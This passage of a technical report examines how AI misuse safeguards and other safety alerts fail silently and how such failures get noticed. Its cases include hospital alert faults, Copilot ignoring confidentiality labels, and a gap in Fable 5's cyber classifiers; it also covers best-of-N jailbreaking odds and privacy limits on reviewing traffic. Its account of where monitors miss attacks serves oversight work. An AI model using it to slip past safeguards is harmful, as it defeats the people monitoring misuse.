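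Safety engineers take the opposite view. The standard's category for rarely needed functions covers those needed at most once a year, so Google's rule would make all of them candidates for removal. An emergency valve that hasn't closed in ten years may still be needed in the eleventh. Removing it because it hasn't been needed would take into account how rarely accidents happen but ignore how bad one would be.

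Google's complaint about interruptions concerns alerts that fire too often, so it doesn't apply to a trigger that never fires. A trigger tested with monthly seeds is also no longer "rarely exercised". The objection about complexity still holds, because somebody has to maintain the detector, retrain it after model updates and investigate failed tests.

Whether that cost is worthwhile depends on the harm the trigger would prevent. Suppose it costs $20,000 a year to keep, a true case comes once in 50 years, and the trigger works 98% of the time with a recall of 90%. It would then stop a true case in about 1.8% of years, so it pays for itself if a single case would cause more than about $1.1 million in damage. A trigger against help with biological weapons would easily meet that threshold, but one that stops a chatbot from recommending a competitor's product would not.

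It also matters whether anything else would reveal a missed case. If Google removes a server alert that never fires, users will probably complain when the server fails, but nobody complains when a trigger misses a misuse request.

Once seeds have shown that a trigger works, its silence is better evidence that few such cases occur. If recall on cases like the seeds is at least 94%, and a year of regular tests has found no faults, then a year without firings means there were probably no more than about three such cases, however many requests the service handled. That may be a good reason to remove a trigger for an ordinary nuisance, but three cases a year of catastrophic misuse would be far too many. The trigger may also have deterred people who know about it, in which case removing it would bring them back.

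Google's rule therefore makes sense for a trigger if missing its target would do little harm, if another trigger already catches the same cases, or if the product it was built for no longer exists. If one missed case could do great harm and nothing else would catch it, the operator should keep the trigger and go on testing it.

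## Case reports and surveys: how silent failures were noticed

Documented failures show how long a safeguard can stay broken and what eventually exposes it. Planned tests and alarms revealed few of them. The most detailed accounts come from hospitals, where researchers had years of logs and could question the people who had edited the rules.

### Four malfunctions at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in the in-house alert system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each fault, they fitted a linear model to the alert's daily firing counts from when it was working normally, allowing for growth over time and for weekends, and used it to estimate how often the alert should have fired while it was faulty. This estimate is the expected count λ from the Bayesian formula above, calculated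 afterwards.

The first alert reminds doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who have taken amiodarone, a heart drug, for at least a year. In November 2009, the hospital changed its internal code for the drug from 40 to 7099 but didn't update the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert went on firing for them. For the first year the fault had no effect, because no patient with the new code was due for a test yet. After that, firings fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. Over the whole period the alert fired 23,519 times instead of an estimated 33,293, a shortfall of 29%.

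Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, more than three years after it began. He was demonstrating the system for a comparison of suppliers' products and picked this alert as an example, but it didn't fire for several test patients who should have triggered it. The demonstration was in effect an unplanned seeded test. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

A control chart could have caught the fault earlier. The model implies about 850 firings a month, which would put the lower limit about 10% below the average, and the count probably fell below that well before 2013. But this works only if the chart keeps its original average, because an average recalculated every few months would fall along with the firings.

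After this discovery, the team plotted the firing history of all 201 active alerts. The plot for an alert that suggests a blood lead test for two-year-olds immediately looked wrong. (Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children.) The alert had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four fired normally. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed about 177,000 firings, or 208 a day. It affected far fewer children than that, because the alert can fire several times in one visit. At that rate, a single weekday without firings would have been enough to show that the alert had failed, but nobody was monitoring the count.

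The cause was harder to find. The manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the edits. The team restored old backup tapes and found that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match. A condition with no values was always false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had opened the wrong rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the alert had been working for more than a year before the team learned that it had stopped.

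The other two faults made alerts fire too often. A software upgrade that was only supposed to tidy the code set off reminders for the wrong patients across the whole system, producing 1.24 million reminders instead of the expected 381,000. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

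In the last case, a server restart broke an external service that sorts drugs into classes. The service then listed no drugs as antiplatelets, so an alert recommended aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, nearly four times the expected number. Users began complaining almost at once, but finding the cause took weeks. It was lucky that the fault made the alert fire too often. The same restart would have silenced a rule that looks for patients taking an antiplatelet drug, such as one that warns of bleeding.

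The paper is inconsistent about how these two faults were discovered. Its methods section says that all but the first fault were found through firing data, while the case descriptions say that users reported the last two. Both could be true if the team picked out spikes on its graphs that users had already complained about.

### What users report

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues sent a survey to a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 experienced four or more a year. None was totally confident that existing procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

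| How the officers' organisations found malfunctions | Respondents, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Reports from users | 24 |
| The officer's own use of the system | 14 |
| Ongoing testing | 9 |
| Reviewing reports on how the alerts performed | 6 |

The sample of 29 wasn't random, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge, and an officer who has just dealt with a broken alert has more reason to answer such a survey. If it had been random, 27 out of 29 would mean that between 77% and 99% of hospitals had experienced a malfunction. The results also don't separate alerts that fired too often from alerts that stopped. User reports may top the table mainly because users can see when an alert fires too often. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found that the same causes, including changed codes, software upgrades and the transfer of rules between systems,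 recurred across organisations and record systems.

A series of nine cases shows the difference between the two kinds more clearly. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected faults in which a rule mishandled the way a patient takes a drug, for instance as a tablet or as eye drops. Three of them caused missed alerts:

- An alert suggests treatment to smokers who aren't receiving any help to quit. It didn't fire for smokers using a varenicline nasal spray, because varenicline tablets help people stop smoking. The spray treats dry eyes.
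- Alerts at several organisations recommend beta-blockers for certain heart patients. They didn't fire for patients using timolol, a beta-blocker that comes as eye drops for glaucoma.
- An alert warns when a patient is prescribed two anticoagulants at once. A general setting told it to ignore duplicates taken by different routes, so it didn't fire when one was a tablet and the other an injection.

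One of the researchers found the first of these when he saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and checked his organisation's drug lists. Wright and colleagues don't explain how the other two were found, or how long any of the three lasted. By contrast, users exposed three of the false-alarm faults in the series through comments they typed when overriding an alert, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

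A firing count would have been little help in finding the missed alerts. Few smokers use the nasal spray, so the smoking alert kept firing for nearly everyone else. The anticoagulant setting may have been wrong from the first day, so its count may never have dropped. A seeded test with a nasal-spray patient would have exposed the fault in the smoking alert, but anyone who thought to test that case could have corrected the rule directly.

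### Finding failures by reading the output

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest record of silent failures in an AI system, covering 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. It is the earlier study of the agent whose observer passed shadow mode without firing. In each incident, the system was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. Most were ordinary software faults rather than broken triggers, but the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks meant to catch such problems.

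The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved a note that it had completed a task under a file name that the surrounding software reserves for control messages. The note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code, which the software deleted before delivery. The user received no replies, although every component was working as designed.

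In the longest case, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the disk. It also denied access to the tools Wu was using to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded the empty result as "normal". An operator makes the same mistake by storing a score of zero when the detector didn't run.

Alarms also failed during a nine-hour outage. A filter for quiet hours suppressed both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A monitoring program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and the script that restarted the service reported success without checking that the service worked. In another incident, a new daily analysis never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and a job that never runs leaves no log to search for errors.

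About 70% of the failures were found by a person reading the output as a user would. The clues were often small, such as a digest that "looked shallow" or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would not have become silent. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, without an independent check.

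Wu also asked whether the daily audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught the failure. It could not have fully caught any of them, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would mostly or fully block a repeat of 13 of the 15. The result for the earlier audits is circular in the same way as the test figure, but the result for the added checks is not, and it supports writing a permanent test after each failure.

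In one clear case, deliberate testing exposed the failure. Wu broke something on purpose to confirm that a new check would fail, but the check passed, which led to the discovery of the 67 checks that had been executing empty strings for months.

Reading the output is harder to automate than these results might suggest. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, a program that reads the text could clearly have caught only 3 of 24 incidents. Noticing failures by reading the output also depends on a reader who wants the system to work, and unlike Wu, most people who send misuse requests don't.

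### Faults that outsiders found

Customers do report failures of safeguards that protect them. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can set a rule that stops the Copilot AI assistant from processing emails labelled confidential. In early 2026, Copilot Chat ignored this rule for messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

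TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) points out that the customers had configured their rules correctly. It is unclear when the fault began, but it lasted at least 20 days and perhaps much longer. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft said the summaries reached only people who already had access to the emails.

The Office365ITPros writer belonged to an affected organisation but learned of the fault only when a reader mentioned it. The writer then sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot declined to reveal the contents because the fix had already arrived. A month earlier, the same test would probably have exposed the fault, since a sent message is normally stored in Sent Items. A total count of blocked emails might have looked normal because the rule still worked in other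 folders, but a count for each folder would have shown zero for the two where it failed.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found a fault in Twitter's detection of known child abuse images by running their own detector on the same traffic. They used PhotoDNA, software that compares images with a database of known child abuse images. Between 12 March and 20 May 2023, it found more than 40 known images in about 100,000 tweets, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). Twitter told the team that it had since improved its detection, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Twitter Missed Dozens of Images of Child Sexual Abuse, Researchers Say*.

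The dates are those of the Stanford study, so they don't show when the lapse began. The method works well for known images because a match needs little human judgement. It would be much harder to apply to conversations with a language model because they are private. Outsiders can't scan them as they can scan tweets, and can only send the model requests of their own.

Researchers at Amazon found a gap in Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of the model's launch on 9 June 2026. Their report reached the US government, which on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

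Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to service the next day.

Anthropic considered the gap narrow from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that such a finding shouldn't lead to a commercial model being recalled, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. After investigating for two weeks, the company still held that the gap had opened up only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution and which weaker models could also do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards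 and found them extraordinarily strong, but they were judging the safeguards as a whole, which doesn't settle how serious this gap was.

Counting how often the safeguard fired could not have revealed the gap. Anthropic's settings were cautious and users were already complaining about false positives, so the safeguard would have looked overactive in the log.

### Watching the harm instead of the safeguard

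Facebook's engineers noticed a fault in one of their systems by watching what users saw. The system reduces the reach of some posts without deleting them, including posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on an internal report, describes how the system began showing some of those posts to more people instead. Views of repeat offenders' posts rose by as much as 30%.

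The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation and couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and returned several times before they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. According to the internal report, as many as half of all News Feed views may have been exposed to potential "integrity risks" during this period. Meta confirmed the incident to The Verge but said its internal metrics had shown only small, temporary increases on five occasions, with no meaningful long-term effect.

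Fact-checkers had already identified many of the posts, so the fault was in the action taken on them. A count of flagged posts would have looked normal. Facebook could see the failure because it measures how often people view each post and has fact-checkers who label some posts. An AI company has no comparable measure of what people do with an answer after they leave the chat.

### Who noticed, and would a count have helped?

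The next table puts the cases together. The last column is a judgement based on how each fault worked.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Who or what noticed | Would a firing count have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid alert used an old drug code | 3 years and 3 months | A chance demonstration | Slowly, against a fixed average |
| Lead-test alert had two impossible conditions | 850 days | A review of firing graphs, after the fault had ended | Yes, within a day or two |
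| Software upgrade set off alerts for the wrong patients | A few days | Users | Yes, at once |
| Antiplatelet alert lost its drug list | 19 days | Users | Yes, at once |
| Smoking alert mistook a nasal spray for treatment | Unknown | A chance advertisement | No |
| Beta-blocker alerts counted eye drops as treatment | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| Anticoagulant alert ignored mixed routes | Unknown | Unknown | No, if the setting was wrong from the start |
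| Wu's agent, 22 incidents | 13 hours to 60 days | A person reading the output, in about 70% of cases | For some, such as the job that never ran |
| Copilot ignored confidentiality rules in two folders | At least 20 days | Customers | Only if counted by folder |
| Twitter missed known abuse images | Unknown | Stanford researchers | Only if matches dropped sharply |
| Fable 5's classifiers missed a type of request | 3 days in public use | Amazon researchers | No |
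| Facebook's demotion of posts failed | 5 months with visible effects, from a bug dating to 2019 | Engineers watching views | Not from a count of flagged posts |

Outside Wu's collection, nine of these faults involved a safeguard that failed to act, and we know how seven were found. Outsiders or customers found three, two were found by chance, and two turned up in the organisation's own data. No scheduled test or alarm on a firing count found any of the seven. Users immediately reported the two faults that caused too many alerts.

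Firing counts can still be useful. The lead alert was silent for more than two years in a log that nobody plotted, and Kassakian and colleagues found four more faults as soon as they plotted theirs. But the lead alert is the only one of the nine that a total count would certainly have exposed quickly. Several others affected a small part of the traffic or a type of case the safeguard had never caught.

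For misuse triggers, outside testing is probably the best channel in the table, because ordinary users have little reason to report a missed case. After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible ways past its cyber safeguards. People inside an organisation may also know about a fault without telling anyone who can fix it. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised software developers and the staff responsible for patient safety.

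### Failures missing from the record

All these accounts omit failures that nobody has noticed, which makes faults look rarer and shorter-lived than they are. Suppose 100 triggers break on 1 January. Half the faults are conspicuous, and someone notices each of them within a month. Each of the others has only a 10% chance of being noticed in the first year. At the end of December, the record contains 50 conspicuous faults and about five quiet ones, so 91% of recorded faults were noticed within a month, compared with only half of all faults. About 45 triggers are still broken.

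Wu acknowledges this bias and notes that the true upper end of the 13-hour to 60-day range is unknown. Publication is another source of bias, because a company that finds and repairs a dead trigger may never tell anyone. We know about the hospital cases because researchers had access to the logs and wanted to publish, and about the Facebook case only because The Verge obtained an internal report.

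A collection of incident reports doesn't include the total number of cases, so it can't give a failure rate. Examining a fixed set of cases, whether or not anyone has complained about them, partly solves this. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of AI agents carrying out tasks from two security datasets and confirmed silent failures in 170, or about 17%. These were mainly security problems that the tests didn't catch, so the rate is weak evidence about triggers on live traffic. To find out how likely its own triggers are to be dead, an operator has to test all of them, including those that nobody suspects.

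## Privacy limits on inspecting real traffic

An operator that sets out to test all its triggers may not be allowed to read much of the traffic they check. Contracts with customers, the operator's own promises and data protection law all restrict who can look at a conversation. This affects some methods far more than others:

| Method | What the operator has to keep or read | What it can reveal |
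|---|---|---|
| Counting evaluated requests and firings | Totals for each segment | A silent trigger or a missing detector |
| Comparing live scores over time | Scores, plus an account code to correct for near-identical requests | Score drift |
| Seeded tests and stored prompts | Text the operator wrote or chose | A broken link in the chain |
| Reviewing firings | Conversations that set off the trigger | Precision |
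| Reviewing requests on which the trigger did not fire | Conversations that look harmless | Recall on real traffic |
| Following accounts | Many conversations from one sender | Attacks spread over several requests |

The detector has to process the text of every request, but the software can then discard the text and keep only the score. The first three methods therefore work even if the operator has promised not to store conversations.

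Totals don't show how many firings were false or how many true cases the trigger missed. On the invented day in the first section, the totals would have been the same if all 25 firings had been false and the trigger had missed all 20 true cases. Scores can show which requests came close to the threshold, but not which of those are missed cases.

### Why Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models, which it calls "Mythos-class", for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person reads any of it, and to delete nearly all of it after that period. The change affected organisations that had previously used Claude without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic already stored conversations from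 its consumer plans.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If a trigger has a 99.5% chance of catching each variation, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 300 still has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. An operator that discards each request immediately can measure a recall of 99.5% and never learn that most of these attacks succeed.

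Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some misuse involves stolen company credentials and is hard to detect without looking for abnormal behaviour over time.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Banks, hospitals and law firms objected most. According to Anthropic, many customers accepted the safety argument, but they have to notify their own clients and change contracts if another company stores their data. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so customers wanted their own trained staff to review flagged conversations. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement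 for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the policy led Microsoft and others to restrict internal use of the models.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention.

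But Willing's headline is an overstatement. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November 2026, still lists 30-day retention as the default for every Mythos-class model, and Anthropic can withdraw the temporary exemption. Its real-time classifiers still run on exempt traffic, so triggers can still fire there, but the exemption affects what the company can check later.

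### Stored conversations that nobody may read

Retaining conversations isn't enough to allow the random sampling that the section on human review relied on. By default, Anthropic staff cannot read retained business conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged them. Microsoft is stricter about its Azure service, where reviewers can open a conversation only if the monitoring system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They need a manager's approval each time, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, they must be located there.

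These privacy rules are sensible, but they create verification bias because people read only the conversations that an automated system has flagged. A second detector helps because reviewers can then read conversations that it flagged but the trigger did not, though they still can't see cases that both miss.

Deletion also biases the traffic available for later inspection. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention contract. It deletes unflagged Mythos-class traffic after 30 days. If engineers build a better detector in December and want to know what the old one missed in August, they will find only what an automated system flagged at the time, which makes the old detector look better than it was. An operator can avoid part of the problem by keeping reviewers' labels after deleting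 the text, but nobody can then recheck a disputed label.

### Exemptions at OpenAI and Microsoft

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, both of which leave prompts and responses out of these logs. Zero Data Retention also stops some features from storing data for their own use. But if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's contract.

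OpenAI can withdraw these exemptions for particular models and customers after written notice. Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring only to customers with a dedicated account team or in an eligible programme, and warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. The next table compares the arrangements, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms from November 2026 and Microsoft's from May.

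| Arrangement | Prompts and responses kept | Who at the provider may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos-class default | All, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, EFS | In the customer's own cloud, if it chooses | Nobody has to |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | None, except flagged images | Reviewers of those images |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Those that classifiers flag | Human reviewers |
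| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Microsoft, default | A sample, after signs of abuse | Authorised staff, if flagged or part of a pattern |
| Microsoft, modified monitoring | None | Nobody |

OpenAI uses Safety Retention to investigate or prevent severe risks, but even then people see only what the classifiers have flagged, so they don't see the cases the classifiers miss.

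Under modified monitoring, Microsoft may still have AI models review prompts and responses as they pass through. If these models find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

### Recall on exempt traffic

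A recall estimate applies only to the traffic that reviewers sampled. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 300,000 are exempt from review. In the other 700,000, the trigger catches 15 true cases and reviewers estimate that it misses five, so estimated recall is 75%. The trigger also fires ten times on the exempt traffic. If all ten firings are correct and the trigger misses nothing there, recall for the whole service is 25 out of 30, or 83%. If all ten are false and the exempt traffic contains 30 true cases, recall is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Reviewing more of the 700,000 makes the 75% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow the range for the whole service.

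An operator who assumes that recall is the same in both parts may be wrong. Exempt customers are mostly large organisations that the provider has vetted, so they may have fewer true cases. Their requests may also contain long contracts or entire codebases, and the Gemini probes described earlier missed most attacks in long prompts until Google DeepMind retrained or redesigned them. A credential thief would probably prefer an account that nobody can review.

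Seeded tests are the best remedy available, because the operator wrote the text and can read it freely. The seeds should come from a test account with the same exemption as real exempt customers, since the software may handle exempt traffic differently. An engineer might implement zero retention by deleting the whole log row when only the text needed deleting. The firing count for exempt customers would then be zero even if the trigger worked. A seeded test would reveal this error, but it couldn't show how often real exempt requests resemble the seeds.

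Customers can also do some of the reviewing. If 50 of them each read 2,000 randomly chosen requests of their own and report only how many missed cases they found, the provider gets 100,000 labels without seeing any text. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30 missed cases per million requests, assuming the customers are typical and label correctly. Customers would need a reason to take part, because the reading takes days and a bank, for example, gains little from it.

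### Summaries that hide small groups

Language models can also read conversations and pass on only a summary. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic developed the best-known system of this kind, which they describe in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. The software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
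3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. The software removes groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's results with those of Anthropic's existing classifiers and found that the classifiers sometimes failed to flag harmful content when a user asked for a translation. An operator could look for similar gaps by calculating the trigger's firing rate for each group of conversations and investigating groups that look dangerous but rarely set it off.

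The last step makes this less useful for rare targets. Suppose ten people a day send a request that the trigger misses, and the minimum group size is 100 accounts. Their group won't appear in any daily summary. Ten days of traffic would include 100 such accounts if different people sent the requests each day, but the software would also have to recognise their requests as a separate group among ten million. It might instead put them in a large group called "chemistry homework".

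*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Clio's minimum group size does not. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one user. The system groups conversations with a noisy procedure, keeps only groups whose noisy counts are large enough, and writes summaries from noisy counts of keywords.

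The guarantee makes small groups even harder to find. In a simple version, each user belongs to one group, the privacy parameter (defined below) is 0.5, and a group with a single user has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A group then appears only if its noisy user count exceeds about 27, so a group of ten users would appear about once in 11,000 attempts.

### Differential privacy and a count of zero

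Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one user's data and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so any result is at most about 1.65 times as likely with a person's data as without it. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

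If each user can change a count by at most one, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to make the count ε-differentially private. The distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 at ε = 0.5.

For a trigger that fires 500 times a day, this noise is negligible, because the count already varies by about 22 by chance. It matters much more when the true count is 3, because in practice the operator can't tell 3 from 0. A day with no firings would produce a reported count of 3 or more 11% of the time, and a day with three firings would produce a count of zero or less equally often. If the operator chose a cutoff that the reported count would exceed on only 5% of days with no firings, it would exceed that cutoff on only 22% of days with three.

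We can also work out how noise weakens the case that a silent trigger is dead. With exact counts, silence multiplied the odds by e^λ, where λ is the number of firings expected from a working trigger. If the true count is k, a reported value of zero or less is e^(−εk) times as likely as it would be with a true count of zero. Averaging this over the counts that a working trigger might produce, such a report multiplies the odds by only

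e^(λ(1 − e^(−ε)))

At ε = 0.5, the exponent is 0.39·λ.

| Expected firings if working (λ) | Probability dead after an exact count of zero | Probability dead after a noisy count of zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 3 | 51% | 15% |
| 5 | 89% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Both columns assume an initial suspicion of 5% and that each firing comes from a different user. If one user could add 50 firings to the count, the noise would have to be 50 times as large. Counting each user only once would avoid the extra noise but leave out some real firings.

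Pooling over longer periods helps most if the operator adds noise only once. Three firings a day from different users add up to 90 in a month, and a single monthly count has a standard deviation of only 2.8. Adding up 30 noisy daily counts gives a standard deviation of 15.5 and weakens the privacy guarantee for someone who sets off the trigger every day, because the ε values add up to 15. But a monthly count can leave a dead trigger unnoticed for weeks. And if a working trigger fires only once in 100 days, the operator would need about three and a half years of noisy counts with no sign of a firing to be 89% sure that it was dead, compared with 500 days of exact counts of zero.

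A count needs noise only when it goes to someone who shouldn't learn about individual users, such as another company or the public. An engineer who is allowed to see the exact log should use it. Test firings don't need noise either, since they contain no user data.

### Automated review inside sealed hardware

Another approach is to let software read all the traffic while preventing people from reading any of it. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's administrators can't read. Through remote attestation, the hardware provides a signed fingerprint of the program, so a customer can check which code is running before sending it any data. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that such methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also acknowledges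 unsolved problems, including some with appeals, incidents and software updates.

OpenAI has begun offering Private Safety Processing, which has the same aim. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If the systems identify a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal.

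This could catch some cases that a single-request trigger misses, but it is less useful for counting them. In the section on human review, the reviewing model produced 1,009 flags, which people could read to find the nine real missed cases. If the same model runs in a sealed system that reports only totals, the provider can't tell that nearly all of the 1,009 are harmless.

The provider may even be unable to estimate precision, because it depends on customers to say which alerts were correct. Customers have more reason to report a false alert that interrupted their work than a correct one that involved their own employee. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect requests from stolen accounts at several companies.

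### What European law requires

EU law allows operators to read conversations under certain conditions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. Article 5 also requires the company to collect only the data necessary for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. Reviewing a small random sample to measure recall is easier to justify under these rules than keeping every conversation in case it proves useful. The regulation contains no general ban on storing data for 30 days, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements is too broad. A bank may still have promised its clients stricter privacy protections than the law requires.

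By contrast, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't apply to every chatbot, and many have yet to take effect. A log of scores, thresholds, versions and actions could meet much of the need for records without including the full text of conversations, but it may still count as personal data if it contains account codes.

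### When EU providers stopped scanning messages

Privacy rules can also stop detection. In December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect the confidentiality of communications, began to cover private messaging services. Facebook, among others, stopped scanning messages in the EU for child sexual abuse material. Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea pentru abuzuri sexuale*, which relays an article from The Guardian, says that reports from EU accounts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them, fell by 58% over 18 weeks. In 2021, lawmakers temporarily exempted voluntary scanning from the rules.

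Nobody measured how much abuse took place in those weeks, so the 58% fall in reports doesn't prove that abuse stayed constant. But the timing fits the end of scanning, and there is no obvious reason why more than half of the abuse would have stopped just then. If abuse did stay constant, the share that led to a report fell to 42% of its earlier level. An analyst with only the report counts might have concluded that the new rules had made children safer.

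The exemption has since lapsed and returned. In March 2026, the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, as Calea Europeană's *Abuzul sexual asupra copiilor online* reports, and the exemption expired on 3 April. Google, Meta, Snap and Microsoft said they would keep scanning anyway, so the number of reports may have fallen less than in 2021. Anyone interpreting the figures for that spring would need to know which providers' detectors were running each week.

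In July, the EU reinstated the exemption until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover encrypted messaging services. If an encrypted service evaluates no messages and reports no abuse, its detection rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The same is true of the firing rate on the batch route with no detector attached.
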